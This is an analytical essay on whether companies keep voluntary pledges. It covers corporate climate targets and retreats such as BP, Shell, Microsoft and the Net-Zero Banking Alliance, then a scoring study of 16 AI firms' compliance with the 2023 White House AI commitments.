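Some companies follow through on climate targets even when their shareholders seem to dislike the promise. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined 2,417 announcements and found that they were associated with falls in share prices. The falls were larger for companies with more credible disclosures, and the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more. This suggests that investors can tell which companies mean to spend money on their targets. The researchers found that companies go ahead anyway because early cuts can benefit them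 later if climate regulation arrives, and because some executives' pay depends on environmental goals.

The 2020 results show how companies treat fairly specific pledges with weak outside tracking. They can't show whether specific wording helps, because every target in the sample had a figure and a date.

### Compliance and effect in climate targets

Aldy and his colleagues point out that a company's emissions can fall for reasons unrelated to its target. The local power grid may have become cleaner, or the company may have sold a factory, which may pollute just as much under its new owner.

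Government policy makes the effect of a target especially hard to measure. Suppose a carbon tax leads one factory to cut its emissions by 20%, while an identical factory in a country without the tax cuts 20% only because its owner set a target. A researcher who compared the two and overlooked the tax would conclude that the target had achieved nothing, when it caused the second factory's entire cut. If the owner of the taxed factory also announced a 20% target, the company would meet it without doing anything extra, and a researcher could wrongly credit the target. Aldy and his colleagues show that regulation can also reduce what a voluntary target adds, because the company has already made some of the cheap cuts it might otherwise have volunteered. Jiang and colleagues compared outcomes only among companies that had set targets, so their study can't separate the effects of targets from those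 of policy.

### Progress towards net zero

Net-zero pledges are probably harder to keep than the 2020 targets were. They usually require a company to eliminate or balance all the emissions they cover, whereas the average 2020 target was a cut of about a quarter. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records. The 61% to 72% fulfilment rate for the 2020 targets may therefore overstate how often companies will meet their targets for 2030 or 2050.

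Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* found that 1,246 of 1,957 large listed companies had net-zero or similar targets, up from 417 in 2020. Of those with targets, 78% had a plan for reaching them, compared with 69% a year earlier. Only 11% met all seven of the tracker's minimum criteria for a credible target. That was an improvement on 90 companies (7%) in 2025 and 45 in 2024, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. The criteria cover things like the target year and which emissions count, so they mainly measure how specific and well planned a pledge is, and a company could meet all seven while its emissions rise.

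Validation by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is similarly evidence of what a company has promised, but it is little evidence of whether the company is delivering. The initiative reviews whether a company's proposed emissions cuts are consistent with the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. It had approved targets for 1,859 companies by the end of 2022, and the number had passed 10,000 by June 2026, according to Sustainability Magazine's *Net Zero in Statistics* (2026). The SBTi's *Target dashboard* lists companies with approved targets as well as companies that have only committed to developing them.

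More detailed assessments of companies' plans are less favourable. NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) assessed the pledges of major companies in food and agriculture, technology, fashion and car manufacturing. None of the 20 companies reached the midpoint grade, and their emissions were still rising, according to Carbon Market Watch's *No corporation gets top marks for its climate strategy* (2025). Many of the companies had targets validated by the SBTi or a similar body. Twenty very large companies aren't representative of the thousands with targets, and the two organisations behind the ratings favour stricter regulation. But the ratings show that a company with a validated target can still have a weak plan.

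### Targets that change before they fall due

Anyone checking these pledges in 2030 or 2050 will need to know their original terms. *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 83% of the companies with targets in Aldy and his colleagues' database revised one before it was due. About 42% of revisions lowered the target, 15% raised it and 44% left its level unchanged. A revision that leaves the level unchanged can still make the target easier to meet by postponing the deadline or counting fewer emissions.

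The 83% is much higher than the 31% of companies whose 2020 targets disappeared, partly because it includes revisions in every direction. But some companies that the earlier study counted as achieving their targets may have lowered them first. If a company kept the 2020 date, its last report to CDP could show 100% progress towards the easier target.

Net Zero Tracker examined changes to climate targets at the world's 50 largest listed companies and found that more companies were weakening or dropping targets than strengthening them. Most of the weakening had happened since 2024, particularly among financial institutions, including banks, and oil and gas companies. Some changes are hard to spot. Tatlow (2026), in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*, found a change to one of Shell's targets in small print on page 49 of a report. Shell had promised to cut the carbon intensity of its products by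 20% by 2030 and now aimed for 15–20%. Volvo similarly changed its 2030 target from a 75% emissions cut to 65–75%, calling this an "adjustment". A 66% cut would meet Volvo's new target but miss the original by nine percentage points.

HSBC made a larger change. It had intended to reach net zero in its own operations, travel and supply chain by 2030, but replaced this with a 40% cut and moved the net-zero date to 2050. Tatlow chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often it occurs. A tracker should keep a dated copy of every pledge, because one that recorded only the current wording could report in 2030 that HSBC had met its target without mentioning that its original target was much more ambitious.

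Other pledges have conditions from the start. Constellation Energy, an American power company, promises entirely carbon-free electricity by 2040, "subject to policy support and technology advancements". The company could miss that date and blame a lack of government support. JBS, a Brazilian meatpacker, went further and said its 2040 net-zero pledge was "never a promise", according to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025*.

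### Technology companies and the growth of data centres

In 2020, Microsoft pledged to become carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon from the air than it emits. Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft admits its carbon emissions grew 25 percent in 2025* that the company's emissions rose by 25.1% that year. Microsoft was building data centres for AI and had stopped buying some controversial energy credits, according to Endicott (2026) in *What Microsoft's raw sustainability numbers tell us*. Such credits let a company report cleaner electricity even if they don't lead anyone to build a new wind or solar farm. Some of the increase may therefore reflect more honest accounting, although Microsoft's use of fossil fuels also rose.

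Microsoft's emissions total depends on what is counted. TechNews' *微軟 AI 資料中心擴建推升碳排，2025 年排放量年增 25%* (2026) gives 20 million tonnes for 2025, up from 16 million. IT之家's *微软承认可持续发展解决方案未能跟上 AI 需求，去年碳排放大增 25%* (2026) gives 34 million, without some of the measures Microsoft uses to reduce its reported emissions. If emissions stayed at their 2025 level, the company would need to remove more than 20 million tonnes in 2030 by the first count, or more than 34 million by the second.

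Microsoft's chief sustainability officer says the target is still feasible (Uko 2026, *Microsoft struggles to fulfill its 2030 sustainability promise amid carbon-heavy AI expansions*). Moon (2026), in *Microsoft's AI drive saw its carbon emissions grow by 25 percent*, judged that AI had "wrecked" it. The pledge isn't due yet, and Microsoft could in principle keep it by paying for enough carbon removal, even if its emissions never fell. But each new data centre adds to the amount it would have to remove.

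Google, Apple and Meta also aim to stop adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere by 2030, while Amazon's target date is 2040. Hale reports that emissions recently rose 25% at Google and 16% at Amazon. Google's figure may cover only its supply chain, so it may not be directly comparable with Microsoft's total. Google has much less control over suppliers, such as the makers of chips and building materials, than over its own offices or electricity contracts.

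Microsoft made its pledge almost three years before the release of ChatGPT and could hardly have planned for the current demand for computing. Keeping the pledge now would probably cost far more than Microsoft's managers expected in 2020, and building data centres more slowly would weaken the company's position against its rivals in AI.

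## What happened to companies that missed or dropped climate targets

Whether Microsoft's managers accept that cost will depend partly on what they expect to lose by missing the target. Jiang and colleagues studied companies whose climate targets ended in 2020 and found almost no sign that investors, journalists or the agencies that rate environmental performance had reacted negatively to the 88 that missed them.

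### Looking for a penalty

To measure investors' reactions, the researchers used an event study, a method for testing whether a share price moved abnormally around a piece of news. Suppose a share usually rises 1.2% when the market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day the company admits missing its target, but the share falls 0.8%, its abnormal return is −2%. A single fall like that could easily be chance, so researchers average the abnormal returns of many companies.

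Jiang and colleagues found no significant abnormal returns or trading volumes in response to companies missing their targets. They looked at three-day periods around CDP's release of the 2020 results to investors on October 11, 2021, the publication of those companies' sustainability reports, and press coverage of the outcomes.

Ratings and press sentiment change more slowly, so Jiang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison for them. For example, if the average rating rose from 60 to 62 after the results came out for companies that missed their targets, and from 65 to 70 for those that met them, the first group gained three points less. That difference is the estimated effect of missing a target. The method allows for different starting levels, but it assumes that the two groups' ratings would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The researchers found no significant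 differences between the groups' earlier trends, which makes this assumption more plausible.

After the results came out, companies that missed their climate targets did not do significantly worse than those that met them on press sentiment or on environmental ratings from two agencies, MSCI and Asset4. American companies that missed their targets also did not receive significantly more environmental proposals from shareholders.

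These results are better evidence against a large, immediate penalty than against a small or slow one. Only 88 companies failed, and the researchers could find exact publication dates for only 50 of their sustainability reports. The data also end in 2021. Most American companies hold their annual meetings in spring, so shareholders who reacted to the October release would mostly have filed proposals for 2022 meetings, too late for the study to count.

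### Few failures reached the press

One reason for the lack of reaction may be that hardly anyone knew about the failures.

| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about it | Received press coverage of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 12 | 48 (7.6%) |
| Failed | 88 | 0 | 3 (3.4%) |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 failed companies. Only 26 companies acknowledged the failure in them, and 16 of those used plain words such as "missed". The press covered three of the 88 failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them. If press coverage were the only way to detect a failure, d in the earlier model would be about 0.03 (3 of 88), and even a severe penalty would give a company little reason to comply.

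The articles about Kraft Heinz and FedEx mentioned the missed target in their headlines. From the day before the article to ten trading days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's 4.2%, after adjusting for market movements. Both companies also received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest that publicity may lead to consequences, and that companies that admit failure may suffer more than those that hide it.

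Two cases are very weak evidence for this. If a share's daily return typically differs from its expected return by 1.5%, the difference over 12 trading days will typically be about 5% by chance alone. Other news about either company could also have moved its share price. Large consumer brands may attract environmental proposals whether or not they miss a target.

### Other explanations for the silence

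The researchers tested four other reasons why nobody seemed to react. One was that investors and raters had reacted earlier, when progress reports showed a company falling behind, but companies that were behind schedule in 2018 or 2019 suffered no clear penalty when that information came out either.

Observers might also have excused companies that missed targets because of the pandemic or because the targets were ambitious. When Jiang and colleagues left out the industries whose revenues changed most between 2019 and 2020, they still found no penalty. When they separated ambitious targets from easy ones, they found that companies that missed easy targets received significantly lower environmental scores from MSCI than companies that met theirs, but no other penalty. That would fit with raters making allowances for difficulty, but the researchers ran many tests, so this one result could be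 due to chance.

Finally, the researchers looked only at industries with high emissions, in case emissions matter little to the value of companies in other industries, such as software. The results were similar. All these tests split an already small group of failures, so they could easily have missed modest effects.

It remains unclear whether people didn't know about the failures or didn't care. CDP gave its data directly to investors, so they could have found out. They may not have looked, since checking hundreds of targets is tedious, or they may have looked and decided that a missed target didn't affect a company's profits. Better tracking would help only if they hadn't looked.

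### Rewards for announcing a target

Companies benefited from announcing their 2020 targets. Long-term press sentiment and environmental scores from Asset4 and MSCI improved significantly afterwards. According to an earlier version of the study, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, sentiment rose by 1.3%, Asset4's score by 2.1% and MSCI's by 3.9%. These gains are small, but if a company gets them for announcing a target and loses nothing by missing it, it has a reason to promise more than it intends to do. Journalists covered 89 companies' announcements but only 51 companies' outcomes.

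Investors' reactions to new targets are less clear. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in the share prices of 90 companies that announced 2020 targets, but found falls in their larger study of announcements. Schnabel, Heidari and colleagues, in *The Impact of Voluntary Carbon Goal Announcements on Stock Returns*, found an average abnormal rise of 0.65% around 188 American announcements between 2018 and 2024, worth about $490 million for an average-sized company in their sample. These studies cover different companies and periods, so both the rise and the falls could be real, but they don't support a general claim that shareholders reward climate pledges.

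### BP and Shell retreat in public

If ignorance explains the lack of consequences, companies that drop their targets openly should suffer more. BP is a good test because its retreat was front-page news. In 2020 it promised to cut its oil and gas output from 2.6 million barrels a day to 1.5 million by 2030. In February 2023 it raised the 2030 figure to 2 million, saying that Russia's war on Ukraine meant the world would need more secure energy (e-mc2.gr's *Why has BP pulled the plug on its green ambitions?*). It announced this alongside record profits (Fortune, 2023).

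In February 2025 BP "retired" all the aims it had announced in August 2020. BP's *Growing shareholder value* (2025) set out plans to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, at least 50% more than it had promised in 2020, and to cut its planned spending on cleaner energy by more than $5 billion a year. "We went too far, too fast," BP's chief executive told investors, according to TerraDaily.

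BP had nevertheless kept its promise to cut emissions from its own operations, which had fallen by about 38% since 2019, compared with a target of 20% by 2025. But that target excluded the fuel its customers burn, so the output target, which was also more costly to BP's business, mattered more to the climate.

BP's shares were down 1.7% on the afternoon of the 2025 announcement. The fall can't be attributed to the climate targets, because the figure isn't adjusted for wider market movements and the announcement also covered debt, cost cuts and share buybacks.

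Shareholders' votes are more informative. At BP's next annual meeting, more than 10% voted against re-electing the chairman, for the first time in at least a decade (The Guardian's *BP suffers investor rebellion at first AGM since climate strategy U-turn*). In April 2026, just under 82% supported Albert Manifold, then the new chairman, compared with 96% for his predecessor in 2024. But some critics wanted BP to act faster on oil and gas, and others objected to its refusal to let shareholders vote on a resolution from the climate group Follow This. The votes therefore can't show how many investors objected to BP abandoning its targets.

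At the 2026 meeting, BP also asked shareholders to cancel climate disclosure duties that they had approved earlier. The proposal needed 75% of the vote and got about 47% (Ferman, 2026, *bp shareholders reject key proposals amid pressure to boost upstream focus*). The duties were a rare example of a climate promise that the company couldn't change alone. BP had retired its targets with an announcement, but it needed shareholders' consent to drop the duties, so they remained in place.

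Shell weakened its 2030 target for the carbon intensity of its products in March 2024. Its chief executive, Wael Sawan, had promised a "ruthless" focus on returns to investors. Many shareholders of both Shell and BP had been demanding higher returns and more emphasis on oil and gas, according to Fortune's *Shell waters down its 2030 carbon reduction target* (2024). Managers under that pressure may have gained by weakening the target (a negative L in the earlier model).

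Despite these retreats, *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025. That figure doesn't show how many had kept the original terms of their targets.

### The end of the banks' alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which asked its members to bring their lending and investments into line with net zero by 2050, had shut down by October 2025. It started in April 2021 with 43 banks and had 144 by October 2024, which held 41% of the world's banking assets, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute.

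The six largest American banks left the UN-backed climate banking alliance between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and early January 2025, according to Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025). AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reported that Canadian and Japanese lenders followed. HSBC and Barclays left later in 2025. The alliance paused its work on August 27 while the remaining members voted on whether it should stop being a membership organization. They voted yes, and it closed on October 3.

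Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance broke antitrust law, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and critics can portray a joint promise to lend less to oil companies as such an agreement. A bank that makes the same promise alone is much less exposed to this objection. AI developers that agreed to slow down together might also face this objection.

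None of the departing American banks cited the political backlash as a reason (BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*). JPMorgan gave no reason. Insurers had been more open when their own net-zero alliance lost half its members in 2023. Munich Re, for example, cited "material antitrust risks", according to NTD's *As Banks Quit UN Climate Alliance, Critics Say Too Soon to Declare*.

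Other observers think politics mainly gave the banks an excuse. *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (Currency, 2025), by researchers who interviewed people about the alliances, argues that fossil fuels remained profitable and the alliances had never made much business sense. The timing of the American exits favours the political explanation, but banks that already found the pledge expensive would also have had more reason to leave once the politics changed. Both explanations are probably partly right.

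The alliance had also relaxed its own rules to keep large banks. At least one committed member, the Dutch bank Triodos, left in April 2025 because a majority had voted for less strict requirements, according to the bank's chief economist (Stegeman 2025, *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat*).

In *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026) found that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2% when they joined, while later signings and exits had no significant effect. They infer that investors at first considered the promises credible but costly, and later stopped believing them.

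Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks as members left the alliance between December 2024 and August 2025. Banks that left had no significant abnormal returns on average, although investors tended to respond better to exits by US banks than to others. On several exit dates, the shares of banks that stayed fell. The researchers suggest that investors saw membership as more costly once the alliance was losing credibility. As in the earlier example of two AI developers, a company that keeps its commitment is at a greater disadvantage once rivals abandon theirs.

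Leaving the alliance did not automatically cancel a bank's own climate targets, and the alliance urged banks to keep pursuing them. But TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025) reported that banks had made "little progress or weakened action on climate change". None of the banks it assessed had promised to end all activities dedicated to new oil and gas fields.

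The net-zero group for asset managers survived by weakening its membership requirements. It suspended operations in January 2025 after the investment company BlackRock left, and in October it stopped requiring members to aim for net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025)). A member that keeps the new pledge may therefore be doing less than a member that fell slightly short of the old one.

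### Commitments that a tracker removed

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) gives companies 24 months to submit a target after they commit to setting one. On March 7, 2024, it removed the net-zero commitments of 239 of the 1,045 companies that had joined its Business Ambition for 1.5°C campaign, or 23% (SBTi, *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed*, 2024). The 239 included Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble, according to edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges*.

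A removal means that a company withdrew or missed the deadline for submitting a target, not that its emissions exceeded one. About 60% of the 239 companies still had approved near-term targets, and Microsoft still had its own pledge to become carbon negative by 2030. Around half of the companies that answered the initiative's survey said that scope 3 emissions made a net-zero target too difficult. That explanation is plausible, but companies knew how little control they had over these emissions when they signed up.

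The removals were visible only because the initiative had changed its policy. Before February 2023, it silently deleted companies that missed the deadline. It then began labelling them "commitment removed", first for near-term targets and, from March 2024, for long-term ones (Kaspereit, 2025, *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets*). Kaspereit reconstructed the old lists from monthly copies in the Internet Archive and found that anyone relying on the current list could miss up to a quarter of the companies that took part in the early years. A fulfilment rate based on the current list would therefore be too high.

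To test whether public labelling makes companies follow through, researchers could compare how many companies met the deadline before and after the change. The comparison would be imperfect because companies joined at different times and the initiative's standards also changed. Kaspereit found that existing research had concentrated on why companies commit, not on what happens when the initiative removes them.

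### When courts call a promise misleading

A company can also get into legal trouble for a climate promise before the deadline arrives. Consumer law generally prohibits misleading advertising, and a promise can mislead customers if it gives them a false impression of what the company is doing now. Campaigners call this greenwashing, using the term more broadly than Lyon and Maxwell do.

In March 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that 15 of 19 environmental claims by the Dutch airline KLM were misleading. Some were vague statements about a more sustainable future for flying, and others exaggerated the benefits of sustainable fuel and tree planting. KLM had already stopped using the claims, and the court did not order it to publish a correction. The airline could keep advertising flights, but its statements to customers about its climate ambitions had to be honest and specific.

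In October 2025, the Paris judicial court found that the oil company TotalEnergies had misled consumers by advertising its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050 and its role in the energy transition while it was still expanding oil and gas production. The court gave the company a month to remove the statements, with a penalty of €10,000 for each day of delay, and ordered it to link to the judgment on its website for 180 days. It also awarded €8,000 to each of the three environmental groups that brought the case.

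Those sums are trivial for a large oil company, and neither court ordered a cut in emissions. Both companies could comply by changing what they told customers. The rulings therefore add legal risk to making an exaggerated promise, but not to breaking an honest one. They may also encourage companies to say less about their climate plans, which would leave outsiders with fewer promises to check.

In 2024 New York's attorney general sued the American arm of the meatpacker JBS, arguing that it had no realistic plan for meeting its pledge to reach net zero by 2040. JBS, which has called the pledge "never a promise", settled in 2025. It agreed to pay $1.1 million and to describe net zero by 2040 as a goal or ambition instead of a pledge. The new wording gives customers a more accurate description, but it also means JBS can miss the date without breaking a pledge.

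## Scoring companies on the 2023 White House AI commitments

Most of the eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House have neither a figure nor a date, which corporate climate targets usually include. Anyone checking the commitments must therefore first decide what would count as keeping them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The September text covers more models than the July one. The Biden administration did not set up a way to monitor what the companies did next.

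Only two of the commitments require companies to publish evidence. The sixth calls for a report on each significant new model. The first covers red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out how it could cause harm. In the White House's September text, it also commits companies to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in those reports. Wang and colleagues, who carried out the first comprehensive check of all 16 companies, counted only the sixth as requiring publication.

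### The scores

Wang and colleagues collected each company's own reports, policies and blog posts up to the end of 2024. They used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to find documents they had missed, and ignored leaks and press reports. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

They called this substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded about half the points at random would agree half the time, so the scorers' agreement was only about midway between chance and perfect. They initially disagreed on an average of seven judgements per company, so a gap of one or two points between companies means little.

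Different versions of the paper give an average score of 52%, 53% or 54%. The figures below come from the table of individual scores in the September 2025 revision, where the companies earned 256 of 480 points, or 53.3%. The text of that revision gives Palantir and Scale AI lower scores than the table does, which would reduce the average to 52.5%. The last two columns separate members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, from the other ten companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

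| Commitment | All 16 | Forum members | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, using insiders and outsiders | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| 2. Share information about risks | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | 23% | 44% | 10% |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| 6. Report on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% | 81% | 54% |
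| 7. Research risks to society | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| 8. Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| All 30 indicators | 53% | 74% | 41% |

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with four points, or 13%.

OpenAI scored zero on five items, though none of these zeros proves that it broke a promise. It lost one point because the researchers found no evidence of a programme for detecting insider threats, such as employees who might steal a model. It lost two more because it described safety problems with its o1 model but did not fully describe the model's limitations, and listed prohibited uses but not appropriate ones. The last two points concerned its trust and safety team and public education about AI.

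### Points for doing nothing

The 92% score for marking AI-generated content is misleading. Eight companies, including Anthropic and IBM, had no flagship model that produced audio or images, so Wang and colleagues gave each of them the full four points by default. Amazon also got its audio point by default. Among the models that could produce such content, the average was 84%, which is still the highest for any commitment.

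Palantir gained the most from this rule. It also received all three points for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, because it doesn't develop frontier models. Seven of its 14 points were therefore default passes. Counting only the indicators that applied to each company would lower Palantir's score from 47% to 30% (7 of 23 points), but Anthropic's only from 80% to 77% (20 of 26). Leaving out all 36 default passes would lower the overall average to 49.5%.

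The paper gives two averages for protecting weights because Palantir received three points automatically. The table includes those points, for a total of 11 out of 48, or 22.9%, while the abstract's figure of 17% excludes them (8 out of 48).

Other points were almost as easy to earn. Every company received one for joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency set up, and another for describing what its model could do. Wang and colleagues noted that market forces clearly encourage such descriptions. A company trying to sell a model would advertise its abilities with or without a promise to the White House, so the second point is evidence that the company complied, but not that the pledge changed its behavior.

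### What a zero means

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Amazon, for example, scored zero for external red-teaming. In an email to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, Schrantz (2025) wrote on Amazon's behalf that the company had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods that drew on their expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In their notes on another indicator, Wang and colleagues also mention external red-teaming in Amazon's technical report. Amazon may therefore have done external red-teaming without publishing enough detail to score above zero.

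Companies have a better reason for secrecy about how they protect model weights, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. But at least one company published enough evidence to earn each of the three points. Wang and colleagues concluded that others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

A score of zero for public reporting is stronger evidence of a broken promise, because publishing was what the companies had promised to do. Only 5 of the 16 companies published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, which required tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. Only five published the results of adversarial testing. However, the commitment lets companies withhold findings about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.

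Some zeros may also concern models that the commitments didn't cover. Wang and colleagues judged Microsoft partly on Phi-4, a comparatively small model, and gave it no point for safety evaluations because the model's technical report included no results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Phi-4 may fall outside the text Microsoft signed in July 2023, which covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and its rivals at the time.

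The scoring was sometimes stricter than the promises. Under the fourth commitment, a company can either create a reward scheme for people who report flaws or add its AI systems to an existing scheme. Wang and colleagues scored these options as two separate indicators. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each did one of the two, which is all the text requires, but scored 50%. If either option counts as full compliance, the average for this commitment rises from 34% to 50%.

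The first commitment lists several kinds of risk for companies to test "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Wang and colleagues awarded a point only if a company covered the whole list, which includes a model's ability to copy itself. Adobe therefore lost a point partly because it hadn't documented such a test on Firefly, its image generator.

### Why Forum members scored higher

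Forum members averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. These are nearly the same comparison, because the six Forum members are all the July signatories except Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September average, which suggests that signing early made little difference in itself, though one company isn't enough to establish this.

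Part of the gap comes from the scoring method. Forum membership alone earned a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Without those two indicators, members would average 73% and the others 42%. The default passes narrow the gap, since most went to companies outside the Forum. With those passes excluded, members earned 74% of the available points and the others 34%.

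Company size explains little of the gap in scores. Apple and Nvidia are among the world's most valuable companies, but Apple came last and Nvidia scored 50%, while the much smaller OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places. However, Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off date, compared with 15 or more for every other company.

Peer pressure within the Frontier Model Forum may have helped companies keep their commitments. The Forum published technical reports intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, and its four founders scored 78% on average, compared with 67% for the two companies that joined later. But companies willing to found a safety association may have taken these issues more seriously from the start. Researchers would need scores from before the Forum existed to test this.

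A more convincing explanation is how well the commitments suited each company's business. A company that sells access to powerful models already has commercial reasons to test them and protect them from theft. Forum members led by 65 percentage points on rewards for reporting flaws and by 50 points on red-teaming, but by only 23 points on applying AI to society's problems, which companies can do without building a frontier model. Palantir was the only company outside the Forum to earn any points for protecting model weights, and it received them by default.

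If so, the commitments may have changed behaviour least at the companies with the highest scores. Wang and colleagues recommended tailoring future commitments to each company's role, as the White House did in 2024 when it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties in commitments against image-based sexual abuse.

### Promises too vague to score

The seventh commitment includes "empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues required a company to name such a team and show that the team has enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's trust and safety team carries out assessments before products launch, and Inflection's safety team can block malicious users. OpenAI failed because its documents described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team. Anthropic also failed, although it stated that accelerating safety work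 was a company-wide goal. These results may reflect how companies name and describe their teams more than how much power those teams have.

Wang and colleagues were more lenient about "protecting children", another part of the same commitment. They gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to credit constructive steps even if a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

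By contrast, Wang and colleagues scored the commitment to help citizens understand AI so strictly that all 16 companies failed. OpenAI and Microsoft had created a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but OpenAI got no point because the fund's description mentioned AI's capabilities but not its nature, limitations and impact. A different team could reasonably have passed OpenAI on this indicator and failed Meta on child protection. Wang and colleagues questioned whether commitments this vague mean anything.

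Companies also interpret the commitments generously when they assess themselves. Meta claimed it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that goes beyond what a company tells the public.

These scores can't show whether specific wording improves compliance. The commitment on model weights is fairly specific, calling for restricted access and a programme to detect insider threats, yet companies scored much lower on it than on the vague seventh commitment. That may be because security measures are easier to keep secret, or because the researchers accepted modest evidence for some of the vaguer promises.

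### Other checks

In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, public reporting and rewards for reporting flaws. The two assessments largely agree, though both depend on what companies chose to reveal. They seem to differ on public reporting, where the seven earned 76% of the available points in the later study. The companies may have improved by the end of 2024, or they may already have been publishing much of this before they signed, which would earn points without counting as progress.

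Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, also published a year after the first signings, was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, the reward schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. He argued that these schemes still complied because the commitment was so vague.

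Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for this commitment. OpenAI may have widened the scheme later in 2024, but the document the researchers cited dates from 2023. If Stein-Perlman was right and both points were mistakes, OpenAI's score would fall from 83% to 77%, below Anthropic's.

OpenAI also received full marks for red-teaming, although a whistleblower had told the Washington Post that the company compressed its testing of GPT-4o into a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and judged OpenAI on a different model, so this account couldn't affect its score. A point on their scale shows that a company documented a practice, not that it carried it out well.

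The Brennan Center also asked companies about the White House commitments, but its published ratings cover only an accord on AI and elections, which 27 companies signed in Munich in February 2024. Companies had up to three chances to describe their progress: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, the accord's website, and the centre's own request. About 85% gave the senator some information, but only 12 of 27 answered the centre, according to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The signatories had promised "transparency to the public", so a signatory's silence is closer to a breach than it would be under most of the White House commitments.

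In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims without verifying them, and its ratings depended heavily on how much a company wrote. It rated Google's work on public education "partially met" in one submission, which mentioned media literacy only in general terms, and "met" in another, which cited a €25 million investment and other specific actions. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings arose because a company had submitted no report.

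### After the change of administration

The White House commitments were meant to last until comparable regulations came into force, whoever was president. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reported that, as Donald Trump prepared to return to the White House, only some of the 16 companies explicitly said they would stick to them. Staying silent didn't release the others, but outsiders couldn't be sure whether those companies still considered themselves bound. The new administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that this didn't undo the commitments.

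In January 2025 Amazon told the Brennan Center that it was still investing in AI safety and security "in line with those commitments". Google replied with a list of its work under each commitment. Both were answering a direct request, and neither said how long it would continue this work.

Anthropic is harder to classify. By March 2025 it had deleted the White House commitments from its website, according to a group called the Midas Project. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour them (People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025)). The deletion resembles a disappeared pledge, but Clark's statement means Anthropic didn't withdraw.

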